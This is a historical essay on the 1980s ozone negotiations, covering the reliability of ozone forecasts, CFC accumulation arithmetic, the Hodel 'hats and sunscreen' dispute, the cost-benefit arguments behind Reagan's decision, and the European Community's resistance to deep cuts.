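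The models were least able to reproduce existing ozone at about the height where they predicted chlorine would do the most damage. They predicted that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy more than half the ozone at 40 kilometres. The total amount of ozone overhead would fall by much less, partly because most ozone lies lower down, and partly because a thinner upper layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that makes new ozone below.

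Against this, the cabinet paper pointed out that all the models gave similar losses for the same CFC emissions. That agreement showed that the models did the calculations in much the same way, but it was weaker evidence that the predicted losses were right. In the international assessment the modellers had used a common set of reaction rates, so any error in those rates, or any reaction missing from the set, would have affected all the models.

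Dozens of ground stations had measured ozone with Dobson instruments since 1960, and together they showed no trend. According to a 1981 industry paper in UNEP's archive, three groups, one of them at DuPont, estimated that ozone had increased by 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 per cent between 1970 and 1979. Each increase was smaller than its margin of error. A later study found a trend of almost exactly zero for 1970 to 1983, give or take 1.2 per cent per decade.

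Two other sets of measurements, however, showed a significant decline in ozone, mostly since 1981. One came from satellites and the other from a few stations using the Umkehr method, which estimates ozone at different heights from the change in light from the sky as the Sun rises or sets. The cabinet paper listed several possible explanations besides CFCs: drifting satellite sensors, the eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón, the El Niño of 1982 and changes in the Sun. It concluded that interpretations of the evidence ranged from no obvious human effect to losses two or three times as large as theory predicted.

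The flat Dobson record, which opponents of controls could cite, was much weaker evidence against the theory than it seemed. EPA's models implied that CFCs should so far have destroyed less than 1 per cent of the world's ozone. The record had a margin of error of 1.2 per cent per decade, too wide to reveal a loss that small, so anyone who believed the models would have expected it to look flat. The satellite readings did conflict with the models. Unreviewed reports by late 1987 showed a fall of 3 to 5 per cent in six years, and if they were correct, the models were underestimating the danger.

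Measurements near 40 kilometres, where the models predicted the first losses, also gave the theory some support, showing that ozone there had declined by about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year during the 1970s. Ozone increases in the lower atmosphere had masked this decline in measurements of total ozone. The general question of ozone trends had to wait for the Ozone Trends Panel's review, which officials expected in late autumn, after the Montreal conference.

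### What thinner ozone would do to living things

According to the cabinet paper, nobody knew how much ozone the world could lose before the harm became significant, except possibly in the case of skin cancer.

Researchers could at least roughly estimate how ozone loss would affect rates of the common skin cancers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that each 1 per cent loss of ozone increases ultraviolet light at the ground by about 2 per cent. From six studies, EPA estimated that each 1 per cent loss would cause 4.8 to 7.6 per cent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. The cabinet paper gave wider ranges. For women in San Francisco, it estimated that a 2 per cent loss of ozone would raise the incidence of one of the two main types by 3.1 to 13.3 per cent.

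The effect on melanoma, which is rarer and more often fatal, was harder to assess. Much of the evidence linked melanoma to sunlight, but some studies found no connection with latitude, and outdoor workers had lower rates than office workers. EPA still concluded that more ultraviolet light would mean more melanoma, though it admitted that no animal experiment explained how.

The evidence on crops and fish was thin. The only long field study of a crop was on soya beans. In one variety, the extra ultraviolet light expected from a 25 per cent loss of ozone cut yields by up to a quarter, but by much less in years when drought had already damaged the plants. For marine life, EPA relied on a study which found that a 10 per cent loss of ozone would kill 6 per cent of anchovy larvae. It extrapolated from these two studies to major grain crops and a limited group of fish and shellfish because it had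 no better data. This is one reason preventing skin cancer makes up nearly all the benefits in its economic analysis.

### What was firm, and why half a cut was not enough

The facts about CFCs themselves were much more certain. *Introduction and Science Summary* (Cox, Wofsy and colleagues), the summary of the 1986 assessment, reports that the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air were growing by about 5 per cent a year, which anyone with the right instrument could check. Scientists calculated from worldwide measurements that CFC-11 lasts for about 75 years and CFC-12 for about 110. The assessors also treated as established the chemistry that Molina and Rowland had described, from the release of chlorine to the loss of ozone.

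CFC-12 was building up in the atmosphere faster than manufacturers' figures for releases could explain, and Cox and colleagues noted that they knew too little about emissions from the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. If anything, the gap suggested that the world was releasing more than those figures showed.

These facts were enough to work out how large a cut was needed to stop a CFC accumulating. Let B be the amount of the gas in the air, E the amount released each year and T its lifetime. In a year the air loses a fraction 1/T of what it holds, so the amount changes at the rate:

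dB/dt = E − B/T

For 1980, the assessors used a CFC-12 concentration of 285 parts per trillion, or about 6.1 million tonnes, and emissions of 433,000 tonnes a year. Given CFC-12's lifetime of 110 years, the atmosphere was losing about 55,000 tonnes a year (6.1 million ÷ 110). Emissions were nearly eight times as large. The difference, 378,000 tonnes, would have increased the amount in the air by about 6 per cent a year, reasonably close to the 5 per cent that scientists measured.

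To hold the amount of CFC-12 in the air steady, emissions would have to fall by 87 per cent, to the 55,000 tonnes that the air was losing each year. After a 50 per cent cut, industry would still add about 217,000 tonnes a year, almost four times the amount lost, so CFC-12 would continue to accumulate, but more slowly.

If emissions stay constant after the cut, the equation has an exact solution, where B₀ is the starting amount and t the number of years:

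B(t) = ET + (B₀ − ET)e^(−t/T)

Starting from 6.1 million tonnes, it gives these amounts of CFC-12 in the air, in millions of tonnes:

| Cut in emissions | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 30.9 | 47.6 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| 87% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0 |

Halving CFC-12 emissions would eventually halve the amount in the atmosphere from the 47.6 million tonnes it would otherwise have reached, but that would still be nearly four times the 1980 amount. Even if all emissions had stopped at once, 40 per cent of the gas would still have been there a century later.

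Most pollutants that governments had dealt with do not last as CFCs do. If a gas has a lifetime of ten years, then after several decades of steady emissions the air is losing about as much of it as people add, so any cut starts to bring the amount down. If people halve their emissions, within thirty years the air holds little more than half as much. A minister used to smoke or river pollution could easily have assumed that halving CFC emissions would halve the problem.

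The calculation above simplifies by assuming that CFCs escape as soon as they are made and by covering only one gas. More careful estimates gave similar results. EPA found that stabilising either CFC-11 or CFC-12 would take a cut of about 85 per cent in world emissions. Mégie did the calculation for total chlorine and found that CFC production had to fall by 80 per cent.

Chlorine would keep building up unless emissions fell by far more than half, and this was true whether the eventual loss of ozone, which forecasters still disputed, was 4 per cent or 19. That strengthened the case for acting before anyone had measured a loss, and for deeper cuts than governments agreed to in Montreal.

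### The prediction in hindsight

Molina and Rowland correctly identified the cause of ozone loss, but the forecasts that followed were badly wrong about where it would happen and how fast. Modellers expected the greatest damage at about 40 kilometres, with a gradual thinning that would be worst at high latitudes. The first large loss came at less than half that height, over Antarctica, and only in spring. In 1984 the Academy published its lowest forecast, a loss of 2 to 4 per cent. By spring that year, a third of the ozone over Halley had gone, while the models still implied a worldwide loss of less than 1 per cent.

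The modellers had taken uncertainty seriously. Johnston and colleagues describe a test in which Livermore ran its model about a hundred times, with and without the added chlorine, varying every reaction rate at random within its margin of error. The spread of the results showed how far errors in the known rates could alter the forecast, but not the effect of reactions missing from the model. The assessors acknowledged that some might be missing "because no one has thought of them yet", as the reactions on polar clouds were.

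Two of Livermore's runs produced enormous losses of ozone. The modellers left both out of the analysis to avoid distorting it, and because the runs contained far less reactive nitrogen than anyone had measured. This was sensible for the world as a whole, but the air over Antarctica in early spring is in fact short of reactive nitrogen.

The summary of the assessment has a similar gap. The draft chapters were reviewed in Switzerland in July 1985 and went to the printers at the end of the year, several months after the news from Halley. The summary reported that chemists had found no significant new cycle of ozone destruction since the previous international assessment, though it listed reactions on surfaces among the special issues that deserved discussion. Within a year Solomon and her colleagues had proposed that such reactions explained the hole.

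So the forecasts had become steadier without becoming more accurate. By the mid-1980s the main groups agreed on a modest loss far in the future, which a government could reasonably have taken as a sign that the danger was shrinking. The models were also wrong outside Antarctica. When scientists later tried to reproduce the losses of the 1980s over the middle latitudes, models with only the old gas reactions fell well short, and those that included reactions on particles did much better.

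The percentages in the first table, from 2 to 16.5, can never be tested. They are based on the assumption that CFC releases would continue for more than a century, and governments acted to end them sooner.

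## The hats-and-sunscreen proposal and the dispute inside the US government

American officials spent the first half of 1987 arguing over what the ozone forecasts justified. The State Department and EPA wanted the treaty to require deep cuts in CFCs. The Interior Department, the budget office and several other agencies thought the science was too weak for that and the cost too high. The dispute became public in late May, when newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested hats and sunscreen as an alternative to controls. President Reagan settled it a month later by siding with the State Department and EPA.

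### An offer that not everyone had seen

The State Department had set out the American aims on 28 November 1986. It wanted an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging CFCs and halons, then scheduled cuts until the only emissions left were from uses that had no substitute on the market. Officials thought this could mean a 95 per cent cut. Regular reviews of the science and the costs could change the schedule or the final target.

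Officials later disagreed about who had approved this position. Benedick told the *Washington Post* that he had been authorised in November and that it was hard to imagine people had not known. But senior officials told *Human Events*, a conservative weekly, that even the working group that prepared ozone papers for the Domestic Policy Council had not learned of the 95 per cent figure until February 1987. The article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone (4 of 9)*, a folder from the files of Nancy Risque, Reagan's cabinet secretary.

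A memo from that February gives the officials some support. In it, Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer then on a White House fellowship, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. His question suggests that the cabinet had not settled the matter in November, although someone who wanted to reopen a settled decision might also have asked it. Gigot preferred a freeze and warned that the administration would either penalise American industry or find itself allied with West Germany's Green Party. The National Security Archive (2024), a Washington group that publishes declassified papers, lists Hodel, the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office, the White House science office and some of Reagan's staff among those who shared his doubts.

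By the end of April, negotiators in Geneva had a draft with a freeze and two cuts. American agencies largely accepted the freeze. They disagreed most about the second cut, of 30 per cent, for which the draft contained two versions:

- The cut would take effect six years after the treaty did, if a majority of the parties voted for it.
- The cut would take effect after eight years, unless two-thirds of the parties voted to cancel it.

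Suppose 40 per cent of the parties wanted the cut and 60 per cent did not. The first version would prevent the cut, but the second would let it go ahead, because the 60 per cent opposed would fall short of the two-thirds needed to stop it. Some American agencies wanted even the first cut, of 20 per cent, to depend on a vote in favour after a scientific review in 1990.

These voting rules determined what would happen if the science was still unclear in the 1990s. Officials who wanted proof first could accept a treaty with a 50 per cent cut, as long as the cut lapsed if the parties could not agree. The State Department and EPA wanted the cut to take effect automatically. They argued that a treaty with only the 20 per cent cut would in some ways be worse than none, because governments would think they had dealt with the problem.

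### What Hodel is said to have proposed

The council met in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on the afternoon of 20 May. Hodel, Benedick and Watson attended. The White House Council on Environmental Quality had warned in a memo that day, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, that it was "quite late for a reversal". No transcript of the discussion has been found. The library lists minutes of the meeting among the papers of T. Kenneth Cribb, Reagan's assistant for domestic affairs, but the familiar story comes from the newspapers.

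The *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published the story on 29 May. A day later, the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that Hodel had urged the administration to consider a "public awareness" campaign as one possible alternative to curbing CFCs. People would protect themselves from the stronger sunlight with hats, sunglasses and creams. TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* went further, reporting that Hodel had recommended against signing the treaty and offered hats and sunglasses instead.

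Hodel's spokesman, David Prosperi, said he did not know exactly how Hodel had phrased the suggestion. The Los Angeles Times noted that he did not deny it stressed urging people to protect themselves. Prosperi said Hodel had no "particular affinity" for such a campaign and described it as one of several options the president should see.

Environmental groups called for Hodel's resignation, and some of their members appeared in hats and dark glasses. The manufacturer of Ray-Bans offered to make Hodel a distributor. A White House official said the hats-and-sunscreen proposal was "not a serious option".

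About three weeks later Hodel gave *Human Events* his own account. "I did not argue that sunglasses and hats and lotions were the solutions," he said, and he did not think the suggestion had come out that way in the meeting. He said the council had been discussing human health. According to him, skin cancer had increased by 750 per cent during a period when nobody thought CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, which suggested to him that people were spending more time in the sun. He thought the government should warn them about sun exposure whether or not it signed a treaty.

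Hodel's account does not fit well with that of his spokesman, Prosperi, who had described the campaign as an option for the president to weigh. Hodel said he had never offered it as an alternative to an agreement. By then he had been mocked across the country for weeks, and he was talking to a sympathetic paper. But Prosperi admitted that he did not know what Hodel had said, and the reporters had not been in the room.

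The council's own background paper makes a milder version of the story plausible. In a passage members received two days before the meeting, the budget office said that changes in behaviour had increased skin cancer and that changes in behaviour could therefore reduce it. Hodel may have done little more than repeat this and ask that the president hear about it. That falls well short of recommending sunglasses in place of a treaty, but a colleague who wanted to embarrass him could easily have used it against him.

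The ridicule also drew attention away from Hodel's complaint about procedure. He thought officials had gone so far in the negotiations without involving the cabinet that Reagan would be "boxed in". John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for the Clean Air Act, also objected to the procedure. He was sponsoring a resolution in favour of an ozone agreement, but he accused Benedick and EPA of negotiating almost by the "seat-of-the-pants". On the day the story broke, before Reagan had considered the question, Lee Thomas of EPA announced that the United States would continue to seek a 95 per cent reduction.

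### Why the idea was better than the jokes

Americans were already dying of skin cancer without any measured loss of ozone. The cabinet paper put annual deaths at about 4,000 from the common types and 5,000 from melanoma. A successful campaign to keep people out of strong sunlight would have prevented some of these deaths even if Molina and Rowland had been completely wrong, whereas controls on CFCs would save lives only if their forecast was at least partly right.

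Margaret Kripke, a cancer researcher at the University of Texas, supported part of what Hodel said. She wrote to Dingell that the common skin cancers develop over decades, so any recent loss of ozone could not have caused the increase in cases over the previous twenty years. Newspapers that had linked the increase to ozone loss were wrong. If habits had caused the increase, changing them was an obvious remedy, and *Human Events* pointed out that education had already reduced smoking.

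Personal protection also needed no foreign government's consent and no new refrigerant. People could adjust it to the sunlight they received, and drop it if the ozone layer turned out to be safe. According to the cabinet paper, ozone would fall by only 2 per cent by about 2010 if CFC emissions grew by 1 per cent a year, so people had plenty of time to start protecting themselves.

David Doniger of NRDC, which had sued EPA, gave the best-remembered reply: "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses." Hodel had overlooked this even though his department was responsible for the nation's fish and wildlife. Doniger's reply is decisive as an argument about principle, but it was weaker as an argument about how much harm to expect, because scientists had far less evidence on crops and fish than on skin cancer.

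In talking points for the 20 May meeting, economists at the Council of Economic Advisers made a separate argument against the proposal: having to cover up is itself a cost. It was "surely worth a lot to people to be able to go outside freely", and a proper accounting would include how much they would pay to keep that freedom.

Nobody at the meeting seems to have had a figure, but a rough one can be worked out. The economists put the cost of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at no more than $13 billion. Divided among the roughly 240 million Americans then alive, that is about $54 each, paid once. If thinner ozone made each of them spend an extra $5 a year on hats and lotion, they would have spent that much within eleven years, not counting the value of time spent indoors to avoid the sun. This comparison is a little unfair to Hodel, because most of the spending would have come decades later,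 when ozone had thinned, and economists give later costs less weight.

The government could also have dropped a hats-and-sunscreen campaign later, but it could not have taken back the CFCs released in the meantime. A campaign made good sense alongside a treaty, and Hodel later said that was what he had meant.

### The economists' memo

Thomas Moore, one of the three members of the Council of Economic Advisers, had sent the White House a one-page memo on 15 May, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987). He asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the paper going to the cabinet, and supplied a draft. The draft used EPA's estimates of the skin cancer deaths that each step would prevent among Americans then alive or born by 2075.

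| Step | US deaths avoided | Value of the deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The first digit of the larger amount is illegible in the published scans, so it could be read as $328 billion, but two checks support $1,328 billion. In the second row, each death avoided is valued at about $1.35 million, so 992,900 deaths come to $1,337 billion. Moore also wrote that the benefits of the first step were about 100 times its cost. With costs of $13 billion, the ratio is 102 to 1 if the benefits are $1,328 billion and 25 to 1 if they are $328 billion.

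Moore called these values a lower bound because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and any harm to crops and fish. He used the higher of EPA's cost estimates to reach the $13 billion, and thought the true cost could be much lower if substitutes proved cheap.

The budget office, which wrote the cabinet paper, used only part of his draft. It kept the numbers of deaths but replaced the two amounts with "hundreds of billions", which understated the larger one. It dropped the $13 billion, the ratio of 100 to 1 and Moore's judgement that the further 30 per cent cut also appeared to be justified. The office was one of the agencies resisting that cut, but it may have made these changes only to save space. The economists put the ratio back into their talking points for the meeting.

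Moore's figures also show how sure of the forecast a government needed to be. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *B* the benefit of controls if it is, and *C* their cost, which the country pays either way. Controls are worth having on average if:

*pB* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*

With *C* at $13 billion and *B* at $1,328 billion, the break-even chance is 0.98 per cent. Someone who thought the chemists were 90 per cent likely to be wrong should still have supported the freeze and the 20 per cent cut.

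The sum assumes that the forecast is either exactly right or worthless. That matters little here, since controls that prevented only a tenth of the predicted deaths would still have repaid their cost ten times. It also assumes that other countries would make the same cuts, that the government cares only about the average result, and that people would neither change their habits nor find better treatments. The break-even chance rises if costs are higher or if hats and medicine do much of the work:

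| Assumption | Benefit if the forecast is right | Cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's figures | $1,328 billion | $13 billion | 1% |
| Costs five times as high | $1,328 billion | $65 billion | 5% |
| Hats and medicine prevent 90% of the deaths | $133 billion | $13 billion | 10% |
| Both | $133 billion | $65 billion | 49% |

On Moore's own cost figures, the first step was worthwhile unless personal protection prevented at least 99 per cent of the deaths and cost nothing. The decision is close only if both conditions hold.

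The further 30 per cent cut, which the cabinet was mainly arguing about, left much less room for error. Moore gave no separate cost for it and said only that its benefit-cost ratio was much smaller. If it had cost another $13 billion, the break-even chance would have been 12 per cent, and the person who gave the chemists one chance in ten should have opposed it. The ratio of 100 to 1 applied to the part of the treaty that fewer people opposed.

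Discounting matters too, because so many of the deaths lay far in the future. If a government discounts at 2 per cent a year, a death in 2060 counts for 24 per cent of a death in 1987. At 6 per cent it counts for 1.4 per cent. Stephen DeCanio, then on the economists' senior staff, recalls that officials understood this as an ethical choice. He writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that once they had decided to treat all generations equally, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. The economist Kip Viscusi thinks governments should instead discount benefits to later generations exactly as they discount benefits within one, and he cites ozone regulation as a case where they failed to.

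Finally, the break-even calculation compares acting now with never acting, but the more careful opponents wanted to wait for the 1990 review and then vote. Moore was reassured that the 30 per cent cut would come only after such a review. Since there would be a review either way, the remaining question was whether supporters or opponents of the cut would have to win the vote afterwards. A ratio of benefits to costs cannot settle that without some estimate of how much people would learn from the review.

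### From the cabinet to the president

The 20 May meeting settled nothing. On 1 June Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the council. He warned that a retreat would damage American credibility abroad and cause a backlash at home, and could lead to controls on American industry alone. He wanted the issue to go to Reagan without further delay. Meese replied on 2 June that he understood the concern, but that the council would continue its review at a faster pace (Office of the Attorney General, 1987).

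Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, briefed Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead for the council's next meeting on 11 June. Whitehead was to seek the council's agreement to keep negotiating for a strong treaty. The members agreed to keep negotiating but still could not agree on the terms.

They took their differences to Reagan on 18 June. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the memo that set out his options, described CFCs and halons as chemicals "believed capable of future depletion of stratospheric ozone" and presented the danger as a prediction from scientists' models. The Council also told him that cost-benefit analysis justified the freeze and the 20 per cent cut, and favoured further cuts "in a majority of cases".

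The economists planned to make their case in terms he would like. In their talking points for the meeting, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), they first admitted that they had been "initially skeptical". They wrote that environmentalists had too often cried wolf and that the council had always opposed unnecessary regulation, but that the data had changed their minds. They then warned that if Congress or the courts forced controls on the United States alone, American industry would suffer and foreign producers would get a free ride.

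Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he had to decide on instructions for the negotiators. "Right now I don't have the answers," he added. That evening Whitehead sent Howard Baker, the White House chief of staff, a letter summarising the State Department's position on each option.

On 24 June Reagan initialled every option that the State Department and EPA both supported, and rejected those that Interior preferred. Even insiders were surprised that he accepted the automatic second cut of 30 per cent. The formal instructions followed in a White House (1987) memo dated 25 June, which repeats the description of the chemicals as "believed capable of future depletion".

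The White House did not publish Reagan's decision, and those who had lost the dispute could not contest it again. When the State Department needed clearance for the September signing, Reagan's lawyers advised officials not to circulate his instructions and to refuse any comments that reopened issues he had decided.

### What decided Reagan

Reagan left no explanation of his decision. Harvard Kennedy School's *Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members* (2025) notes that his two pages of instructions tell the council what it will do but omit the reasons and data behind the reductions. The National Security Archive calls the six days between his diary entry and his initials "something of a mystery".

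The economists probably deserve some of the credit. Benedick wrote that their analysis dismayed the opponents and won over uncommitted officials, and DeCanio thinks economic arguments played a significant part. DeCanio was judging his own office's work, but Benedick had no such reason to favor the economists. They were also more credible than EPA to a conservative president, who had little reason to suspect them of liking regulation. Yet their analysis had been in the White House since mid-May without uniting the cabinet, and Reagan was still undecided on the day of the June meeting.

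Benedick thought Shultz was decisive. Shultz was his superior, so Benedick's word alone is not enough, but the way Reagan decided gives it some support. The options covered matters such as how many countries had to join before the treaty took effect, and a count of skin cancers does little to settle such questions. Reagan followed the State Department and EPA on all of them, so he was probably trusting people as well as weighing arguments. Whitehead's letter also reached the White House at the right moment.

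Nearly everyone's papers mention the threat of unilateral US controls. Shultz and the economists cited it, and the working group gave it as a reason the United States wanted a treaty. They overstated it slightly, since the NRDC settlement did not oblige EPA to impose controls, though Congress could also act. The threat gave even an opponent of regulation a reason to want a treaty, but less reason to want a strict one, unless he believed, as Shultz seems to have, that Congress or a court would make up for a weak treaty by imposing more controls at home.

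Other explanations for Reagan's decision may be true, but they are harder to test because none appears in the papers on which he based it. Surgeons had removed a skin cancer from his nose in 1985, and Shultz later suggested to documentary makers that this and his love of riding outdoors may have helped him see the point. *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed* (Waxman, 2019) also reports Thomas's recollection that Reagan became more supportive once he saw business backing and a market for substitutes. The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened the conservatives in his administration by June 1987.

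The threat of unilateral controls probably explains why Reagan wanted an agreement, and the economists had removed his usual reason for refusing a strong one. Neither explains why he sided with the State Department and EPA on every option. Shultz's influence is the best explanation for that, although the evidence comes mostly from people who worked for him.

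## European Community resistance and the Toronto Group

Reagan's decision of June 1987 gave the American negotiators a firm position, but they still needed the European Community to agree. Its members together were the world's largest exporter of CFCs and second-largest producer. They had been resisting American proposals since 1983, and the dispute had kept limits on CFCs out of the Vienna Convention.

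### Spray cans or factories

Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft of an ozone convention to UNEP's working group in January 1982, and later submitted a draft annex on CFC emissions. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's account, the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays in 1983. Officials from these countries met in Toronto in 1984, and the countries became known as the Toronto Group.

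In January 1985 Canada presented the group's plan on behalf of six countries. Each government would choose one of four options, printed in UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985):

- cut CFC use in aerosols by 80 per cent within four years
- ban all but essential CFC aerosols within four years
- cut CFC use in aerosols by 70 per cent within four years and build no new production capacity
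- cut total CFC use by 20 per cent within four years

Each country would measure its percentage cuts from its own peak year. Countries that chose one of the first three options would extend the aerosol limit to exports within six years.

The Community wanted to cap CFC production capacity. Under its plan, no country would add capacity for CFC-11 or CFC-12, and each would cut its use of them in aerosols to 30 per cent below the 1976 level within two years. Governments would also cooperate to reduce losses from refrigeration, foams and solvents. The Community could claim some support from UNEP, whose governing council had recommended in 1980 that countries not increase capacity. But the council had also called for significant reductions in use.

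### What each plan would have cost its sponsors

The American ban of 1978 had cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent, so the United States could choose either of the first two options and do almost nothing more. Its refrigerator, foam and electronics firms could still use CFCs without limit. Canada, Norway and Sweden had also banned CFC sprays. The Canadian delegate defended the focus on aerosols by pointing out that other propellants cost less than CFCs, whereas the alternatives for refrigeration and foams were expensive.

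The Community's plan was just as easy for its members, who had already made the 30 per cent cut in aerosols under decisions of 1980 and 1982. The European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985) puts European production at about 65 per cent of capacity, with a ceiling of 480,000 tonnes a year. Production was therefore about 312,000 tonnes and could rise by more than half before reaching the cap. The Commission expected production to reach the cap by 2000 if use outside aerosols kept growing at its recent rate. It also reported no particular problem in applying the cap within the Community. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991) later described the 1980 and 1982 decisions as "of limited effect".

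The Commission's figures also allow a rough comparison of the plans' effects on the ozone layer. In 1983 the main Western and Japanese producers sold 212,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols and 433,000 tonnes for other uses. In one scenario, the Commission assumed that other uses would grow by 3 per cent a year. It thought world capacity could safely rise to about 1 million tonnes. The table compares a complete worldwide ban on CFC sprays from 1983 with a cap at that level and steady spray use. Figures are in thousands of tonnes a year.

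| Year | Spray ban, no other limit | Capacity cap, no spray ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 530 | 740 |
| 2000 | 720 | 930 |
| 2010 | 960 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,290 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | 1,740 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, the ban keeps annual output lower until about 2011 and total output since 1983 lower until about 2028. After that the cap does better, and its advantage grows every year. Both plans would have restricted less in practice, since the Toronto Group allowed some sprays and the Community exempted uses that developing countries considered vital. Still, each side was right about the weakness in the other's proposal. The two measures together would have worked better than either alone, but not nearly well enough, because even 530,000 tonnes a year is more than two and a half times the amount of CFCs whose chlorine the stratosphere could remove, by Mégie's estimate.

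### Vienna without limits

At the January 1985 session in Geneva, the American delegate objected that the ozone layer might be irreparably damaged before production reached the cap. He added that once production reached it, countries would have to give up uses that were harder to replace than sprays. The Community's delegate replied that the cap was low enough to prevent a "chlorine catastrophe", in which ozone loss would suddenly accelerate once chlorine passed a critical level. Both men based their concern about this danger on recent model results, but the American concluded that emissions should fall at once, while the Community's delegate concluded that their growth should be limited.

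The European chemical manufacturers' federation then presented calculations by two modellers at a Belgian institute, who found that the threat was distant even if CFC use grew significantly, and that an aerosol ban would add little protection beyond a cap. Canada's delegate raised a different objection, that a worldwide cap could transfer money from developing countries to CFC producers in rich ones.

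Both sides described their plans as precautionary. The Community's draft would have obliged governments to take "all appropriate precautionary measures" against new capacity, while the American delegate called for precautionary steps to protect future generations. The term was also in the draft preamble, so negotiators were using it before anyone published news of the ozone hole. Agreeing on precaution did not help them choose between the plans, and each government could apply the principle in the way that cost its own industry least.

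The working group sent both texts to Vienna as alternatives and recommended that governments keep talking in the meantime. In its paper, issued on 27 February, the Commission called the Toronto plan "a multi-option to disaster". Three weeks later the Vienna conference opened with the dispute unresolved, and delegates adopted the convention without a protocol.

### The European case

The Community's reading of the science was reasonable in early 1985. As the European Commission pointed out, UNEP's scientific committee had concluded in October 1984 that total ozone would probably change little for several decades unless CFC production grew to several times its level at the time. The US National Academy's latest forecast of ozone loss was also far below its 1979 forecast, so a minister who had closed factories because of the earlier forecast would have found the decision hard to defend.

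The case was weaker by the time talks resumed. World production had been growing by about 5 per cent a year, and at that rate European producers would have used up their spare capacity in about nine years. The Commission had itself argued that sustained growth was the danger, so anyone who accepted its reasoning in 1985 had grounds to want a tighter limit by 1987.

Exports mattered a great deal to the Europeans. Robert Reinstein, the American trade official, told ADST that they sold about 40 per cent of their production outside the Community. Benedick recalled that governments opposed to controls said alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work, and that the industries making and using CFCs employed hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

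European officials also suspected that American companies already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create customers for them. Reinstein gave this suspicion some support. He remembered that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British producer, did not yet have substitutes, and he thought the talks had become partly a contest between companies that could move into the new market and those that were not ready to.

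American officials were suspicious too. In a list of questions for a cabinet council meeting in March 1987, the US Department of Commerce complained that EPA's plans depended on HFC-134a, a "mysterious substance" from an unknown source (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)*, 1987). EPA had apparently told the department only that the source was not one of the five known producers. If the Commerce Department could not find out who would make the chemical, a European official could easily imagine a secret American lead. But EPA's international panel had found no sign of a monopoly, and DuPont said it was still years from selling the new compounds.

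Benedick answered the Europeans with his own accusation at a press conference in Vienna on 27 February 1987, saying that some participants seemed to be "concentrating more on short-term profits" than on protecting the environment for future generations. He later told the US Senate that the Community had based its position largely on "self-serving data and contentions" from a few companies, including ICI, Atochem of France and Hoechst of West Germany.

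Companies influenced both sides. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont and ICI both played an important role in shaping governments' negotiating positions. Reinstein sometimes had chemical industry representatives sitting behind him as he negotiated, and he valued their technical advice. Benedick's explanation also fits his third example, West Germany, poorly. The country was home to Hoechst, yet by early 1987 its government was arguing for much deeper cuts than Britain or France would accept.

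### A divided Community

When formal talks opened in December 1986, the Community's position reflected the views of Britain, France and Italy. West Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium wanted stricter controls. Belgium had already banned CFC propellants in aerosols, according to Orval Nangle (1989), an American military lawyer who reviewed the history of CFC regulation.

Members had to agree on a common position before the Community could negotiate, which gave the most reluctant governments a great deal of power and slowed the process. According to EU Monitor's *COM(1986)602 EU* (1986), the decision authorising the Commission to take part in the talks came on 24 November 1986, one week before they began. At that first session, the Commission's representatives circulated model treaty articles with a warning that these did not necessarily represent the Community's formal position.

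By late February 1987 the Community's members still had not agreed. The *New York Times* reported that West Germany was close to the American position and that Britain was "at the other extreme". Heinrich Kraus, a West German delegate, said his government was prepared to seek a 50 per cent reduction and had been pressing other environment ministers to move closer to the Americans. The British delegates declined to say what their country wanted.

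Each member government held the presidency of the Community's Council of Ministers, and chaired its meetings, for six months at a time. Britain, which opposed deep cuts, held it in the second half of 1986, when the talks resumed. Belgium took over in January 1987, followed in July by Denmark, which favoured deep cuts and held the presidency during the Montreal conference. The presidency gave Belgium and Denmark influence over the agenda and the presentation of compromises, but not the power to overrule Britain. Two months into Belgium's term, the Community still could not negotiate officially.

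### From Geneva to Montreal

The Community had already made its first large concession by the opening session in Geneva, from 1 to 5 December 1986. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records the Community's representative suggesting a limit on production, possibly at the 1986 level. The old capacity cap would have let European output grow by half, while a limit at the 1986 level would have allowed no growth. Britain still held the Community's presidency, so the later change of presidency cannot explain this concession.

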